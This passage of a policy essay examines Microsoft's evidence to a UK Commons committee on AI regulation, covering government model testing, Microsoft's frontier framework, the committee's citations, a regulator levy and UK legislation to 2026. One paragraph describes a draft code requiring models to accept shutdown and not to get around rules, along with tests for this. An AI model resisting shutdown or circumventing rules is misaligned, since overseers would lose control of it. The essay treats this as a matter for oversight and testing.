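If so, Microsoft skipped its main safeguard for frontier models on what may have been the first occasion that mattered. A few months later, it told Parliament about the benefits of careful staged release. Nothing suggests that Milward knew. The episode shows that a review is weak if a company can legally ignore it. People who used Bing in India had even less say than those on the later waiting list, because Microsoft had not told them what they were testing.

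### Government testing and the access dispute

At the Bletchley Park summit, several governments and leading AI companies, including Microsoft, agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute to do this. Emran Mian, a senior official in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave the basic reason for involving the state, a worry about companies "marking their own homework".

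A government institute can also draw on secret knowledge about weapons that company staff can't access, and it can compare models from rival developers using the same tests. But the summit agreement was voluntary, so the institute could not make developers submit a model, and it could not block a release if it found problems.

In its final report, published on 28 May 2024, the Commons committee was concerned by reports that the institute had struggled to get access to some unreleased models. It asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish the developer's reasons, since naming companies was about the strongest measure available without a new law.

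In its statements from the time of the summit, Microsoft supported the institute but did not promise it anything specific. Larter called it an "important step forward" and welcomed its partnership with its American counterpart. Larter and the October paper both mentioned sharing information with governments, but neither offered the institute an unreleased model. A developer can share its own test results without letting anyone else run a test.

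Microsoft had a partial excuse because its most capable products ran on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI largely controlled access to those models. Microsoft could still have invited the institute to join its separate product reviews.

### From the 2025 framework to the 2026 draft code

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, Microsoft and other companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks from their models. Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025. It covers models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and models capable of advanced autonomy. Microsoft tests for early signs of these abilities, examines a model more closely if it finds them, and says it will pause development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk enough.

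Microsoft's promise to pause goes further than anything in its October 2023 paper, but the company still decides when the promise applies. In *Action on AI beyond the AI Action Summit*, Microsoft's Natasha Crampton called for a "tight feedback loop" between scientific research, the international network of safety institutes and companies' own frameworks. That would give the institutes useful influence over how companies test, but no power to overrule them. Microsoft has also kept its older procedure of mapping, measuring and managing risk, which it described in its answers to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary disclosure scheme.

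In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. THE Journal reported that month, in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, that the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. The draft addresses the danger Katherine Fletcher raised with Milward in 2023, of an algorithm that people can't switch off.

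Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Rules this specific would at least give testers something definite to check. Testers could, for instance, give a model a task it can finish only by breaking a rule and see whether it stops.

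## What the committee's two reports took from Microsoft

The committee did not cite Microsoft's written submission (GAI0083) in either report, beyond including it in the list of published evidence at the back. The MPs drew instead on Hugh Milward's oral evidence, mainly in the interim report, and on facts about the company from other sources, mainly in the final one.

| Use of Microsoft | Interim report | Final report |
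|---|---|---|
| Place of GAI0083 in the evidence list | No. 51 | No. 57 |
| Footnotes citing GAI0083 | 0 | 0 |
| Footnotes citing Milward's oral evidence | 8 | 1 |
| Paragraphs that name Milward | 6 | 1 |
| Paragraphs with facts about Microsoft from other sources | 3 | 12 |

The final list has 112 entries. It gives a second submission for the Royal College of Radiologists, but only GAI0083 for Microsoft.

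In its interim report, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited only 26 of the 105 documents it had listed. When an organisation sent both a document and a witness, the committee tended to quote the witness. It cited only the witnesses from BT, the trade body techUK and the performers' union Equity, although each had also sent a document. Google was an exception, since the committee quoted both its document and its witness, Jen Gennai. DeepMind sent no witness, so the committee could quote only its document. The committee cited neither company's document in its final report.

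The missing footnote is therefore poor evidence that the MPs ignored or disliked GAI0083, but without a footnote nobody can trace a sentence in either report back to the submission.

### How the committee used Milward

Most of the eight citations in the interim report provide background. Milward supplied the phrase "a new industrial revolution", the observation that AI is not new, and climate change as an example of a problem AI might help with. On jobs, the committee quoted his description of AI as a "co-pilot, not an autopilot", which would augment people's work rather than replace it. Three weeks after he said this, Microsoft announced Microsoft 365 Copilot. The committee mentioned the product elsewhere in the report but did not connect it with the slogan.

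At Q103, Milward called disinformation a huge concern and proposed regulating the use of AI rather than the AI itself. The committee cited that answer in a footnote, without naming him, as an example of the harm that bias can do, but left out his proposal. Neither report quotes his preference for regulating uses, which was the main policy argument he made that day.

### Paragraph 95

The committee presented Milward as a supporter of government policy. Paragraph 95 of the interim report, under the heading "A UK-specific approach", follows a paragraph on the white paper's proposals. It begins, "We also heard supportive sentiments from industry", and then quotes Gennai, Milward and Google's written submission.

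None of the three could have been commenting on the white paper. Gennai and Milward were answering Q135 on 22 February 2023, five weeks before the government published it. Google's submission has an item number close to Microsoft's, so it almost certainly dates from November 2022. The committee's preceding paragraph does not have this problem, because the two witnesses it quotes, a lawyer from DLA Piper and a director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, gave evidence in May.

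The committee paraphrased Milward fairly, but his remark came in an answer about distant dangers, in which he recommended the Warnock inquiry as a model. His words show that he liked durable principles and thought Britain could write some, but not what he thought of the five principles ministers chose, of leaving them without legal force, or of the central team that was supposed to support the regulators.

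There was better evidence of industry support in the same session. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee transcript, Adrian Joseph of BT praised the government's stance as "pro-innovation, sector specific and avoiding heavy regulatory infrastructure at the moment" (Q110). He also said this before the white paper, but he was at least talking about the government's plan. Joseph sat on the government's AI Council, so he wasn't a neutral observer either.

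The final report has a milder version of the same problem. The committee repeated Milward's remark that the EU's approach was "a model of how not to do it", and placed it after criticisms of the finished AI Act by a trade body and by President Macron. Milward was talking about a draft, ten months before EU negotiators agreed the text. The committee did write "proposed approach", so a careful reader could work this out. But by May 2024 the Act had gained duties for general-purpose models, and Microsoft had asked governments to license the most powerful ones. The committee mentioned neither that proposal nor *Governing AI*, the paper that set it out.

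### Emissions and turnover

The committee's final report mostly describes Microsoft as a company and makes little use of it as a witness. It mentions Microsoft's investments in OpenAI and in G42, an AI developer in the United Arab Emirates. It also covers the competition regulator's interest in the OpenAI partnership, the *New York Times* copyright case, and several voluntary agreements that Microsoft had signed.

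In February 2023 Milward gave the MPs a hopeful example about climate (Q112). In India, Microsoft and its academic partners were combining satellite images with temperature records to predict when a heatwave would reach districts with many tin-roofed houses. People there could then lay hessian sacks on the roofs, which cools the rooms below and saves lives. Fifteen months later the committee reported that Microsoft's carbon emissions had risen by 29.1% since 2020. The company attributed this to building more data centres, including the carbon embodied in building materials, semiconductors and servers.

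That figure is a reason to worry about the environmental effects of expansion, but it doesn't measure AI's footprint. The period it covers began two years before ChatGPT's release, and Microsoft's data centres also store email and run ordinary business software. The figure doesn't refute Milward either, since a company can help other people cope with climate change while contributing to it.

The other fact is a calculation about money. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help regulators deal with AI. The committee imagined dividing it equally among the 14 regulators that ministers had asked to publish AI plans, and compared one share with Microsoft's UK turnover for the year to June 2023. It gave only the result, 0.0085%, but the steps are easy to reconstruct:

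- £10,000,000 ÷ 14 = about £714,000 for each regulator
- £714,000 ÷ 0.000085 = about £8.4 billion, the turnover the committee must have used

This fits the *Times* headline in the committee's footnote, which put Microsoft's UK revenues at £8 billion. On these figures, Microsoft UK takes in £10 million in a little over ten hours, and one regulator's share of that sum in about 45 minutes.

The comparison is vivid but somewhat loaded. The committee divided the grant by 14 but used all of Microsoft's UK turnover, which made the fraction 14 times smaller. The entire grant was about 0.12% of that turnover. Turnover isn't profit, much of it has nothing to do with AI, and the £10 million came on top of the regulators' normal budgets. It would be better to compare the grant with what the work costs, and the committee had some evidence on that. Regulators had told the Committee on Standards in Public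 Life that tight budgets limited how fast they could respond to AI. Dame Melanie Dawes, who ran the communications regulator Ofcom, said it would need new resources if the government asked it to do more on AI.

The committee concluded that £10 million was "clearly insufficient". It asked the next government to provide more and to consider a one-off or recurring levy on industry. A levy looks affordable, since 0.12% of one company's UK turnover would have covered the grant.

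Britain already funds some regulation by charging the firms being regulated. The Financial Conduct Authority is funded by fees from the firms it oversees, and Ofcom's charges depend partly on company revenues. But these fees fall on banks, broadcasters and telecoms companies, and a developer that sells them an AI model may pay nothing. If Britain regulates only the use of AI, these customers will tend to bear the cost of supervision as well as most of the duties. A levy on AI developers could move part of that cost to companies like Microsoft.

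A levy wouldn't solve every regulator's problem, however. The Treasury caps Ofcom's spending even though industry provides the money, so Ofcom could collect a levy and still be unable to spend it. Dawes said the cap had been flat in cash terms for years. The committee recorded no view from Microsoft on a levy.

### Where the conclusions match Microsoft's views

The committee and Microsoft agreed most closely on the role of sector regulators. The committee called a sectoral approach "a sensible starting point", and Microsoft also wanted existing regulators to deal with applications of AI. Milward's reason was that the same technology has good and bad uses, and the committee's was that new regulators take a long time to set up. The committee also thought Britain might need stronger central coordination than ministers had planned.

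The committee and Milward disagreed about bias. Milward wanted to deal with it through rules on how the technology is used, while the committee's final report recommended a reporting duty that also covered how companies make it. Developers, as well as the organisations using their models, should have to disclose what they had done about bias in training data and publish statistics on bias in the results. The committee compared this to the reports companies make on their gender pay gaps.

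Microsoft's influence on the committee's position on legislation is harder to judge because both changed their positions. In August 2023 the committee asked for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next session of Parliament that would, at a minimum, require regulators to have due regard to the white paper's principles. Milward had not asked for a Bill, and the licences Microsoft had been promoting since May would have needed a much broader one that placed duties on developers. ITPro's *Microsoft believes the UK can become a "global leader in AI"* reports that the company called for a broader legal and regulatory framework while promising more investment in Britain.

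By May 2024 the committee had softened its position, saying the next government should "stand ready" to legislate if voluntary commitments and existing powers proved insufficient. It wanted ministers to publish the criteria that would trigger a law, such as the computing power used to train a model, and to review them every quarter. Microsoft had moved the other way between February and May 2023, from opposing rules on the technology to calling for it to be licensed, but the committee did not back licensing.

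Milward and the committee also both spoke of urgency, but about different tasks, which need not proceed at the same pace. Milward wanted democracies to stay ahead of China in developing AI. The committee wanted the government to "accelerate, not to pause" its work on regulation, because it feared that the EU's rules would otherwise become the default.

The interim report's proposal on international coordination resembles Milward's view. The committee quoted him saying that "the West" must stay ahead with pro-democracy values, then proposed a forum of countries with "liberal, democratic values" that would protect one another against hostile users of AI. But it also quoted the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who had talked about working with like-minded countries.

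The committee's final report was less supportive of international alignment, rejecting "harmonisation for harmonisation's sake" and calling a global governance regime neither realistic nor desirable. Microsoft gave international partnership its own section in the UK edition of *Governing AI* and was still arguing for it in February 2026. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reported that technology companies would welcome more harmonised standards worldwide. The committee and Microsoft disagree less than this suggests, because Microsoft's Ginny Badanes asked that month for compatible rules, which need not be identical.

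Some of the final recommendations could have cost Microsoft money. Besides the levy, the committee expected AI developers to pay a settlement for past copyright infringements and wanted the competition regulator to act against abuses of market power.

### Why agreement doesn't prove influence

The government had often already taken the positions on which the committee and Microsoft agreed. Ministers proposed relying on sector regulators in July 2022, before the inquiry began, and Microsoft and the committee may each have read that proposal and thought it sensible. techUK's witness called the European approach "very centralised" a month before Milward spoke. The committee later criticised the Act as top-down, which is closer to her wording than to his.

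The Warnock comparison looks most like a borrowing from Microsoft, because the committee's interim report also presented embryology as a new technology that Britain had governed well. The report's footnote cites Warnock's own report and no witness. Milward may have given the MPs the idea, but it is a stock example in British discussions of science policy, and they could easily have thought of it themselves.

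No recommendation in either report can be traced to Microsoft as clearly as the proposal for a National Data Bank can be traced to Air Street Capital, an investment firm. The firm had suggested a "national data bank" that would draw on data from the BBC, government departments and universities. In its final report, the committee described the suggestion, cited the firm, and then recommended a National Data Bank that might include data from the BBC and the NHS.

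The best evidence that GAI0083 influenced a report would be an unusual proposal or phrase that appears in both but not in earlier government papers or other people's evidence. Drafts showing that a passage changed after staff read the submission would also help, as would the recollections of members or clerks. The formal minutes don't help, because they record that the MPs agreed every paragraph of both reports without amendments or votes. They also show that only two of the five MPs who agreed the final report, Stephen Metcalfe and Katherine Fletcher, had been at Milward's hearing.

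A company can also influence a report without being cited in it. Committee members met private companies on a visit to Boston and Washington, but the final report doesn't name the companies.

### The government's replies and the law in 2026

The government turned down the committee's Bill. In its November 2023 response to the interim report, it said it wanted to learn about the risks "rather than rushing to legislate". Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told the MPs the following month that every government would have to legislate eventually, but that this one would not before the election. The law firm Bristows called the British approach "wait and see" in its *ai governance update*.

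In February 2024 ministers agreed to look for gaps in regulators' powers, as the committee had recommended, and announced a steering committee to coordinate the regulators. By the final report, there was no time left to close any gaps they found before the election. The *Financial Times* reported in April that officials were starting to draft a law on large language models, but no Bill followed before the election.

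The Labour government elected in July 2024 replied to the final report, and UK Parliament lists the reply as HC 591. In its first King's Speech, the government had said it would seek to put requirements on developers of the most powerful models. It did not introduce a Bill then, and in early December 2026 Britain still has no dedicated AI law. A parliamentary committee called for one in September. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had indicated that international principles should come first.

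In 2023 the committee warned that if ministers did not legislate before the election, a new law was unlikely until late 2025. It now looks likely to come later than that.
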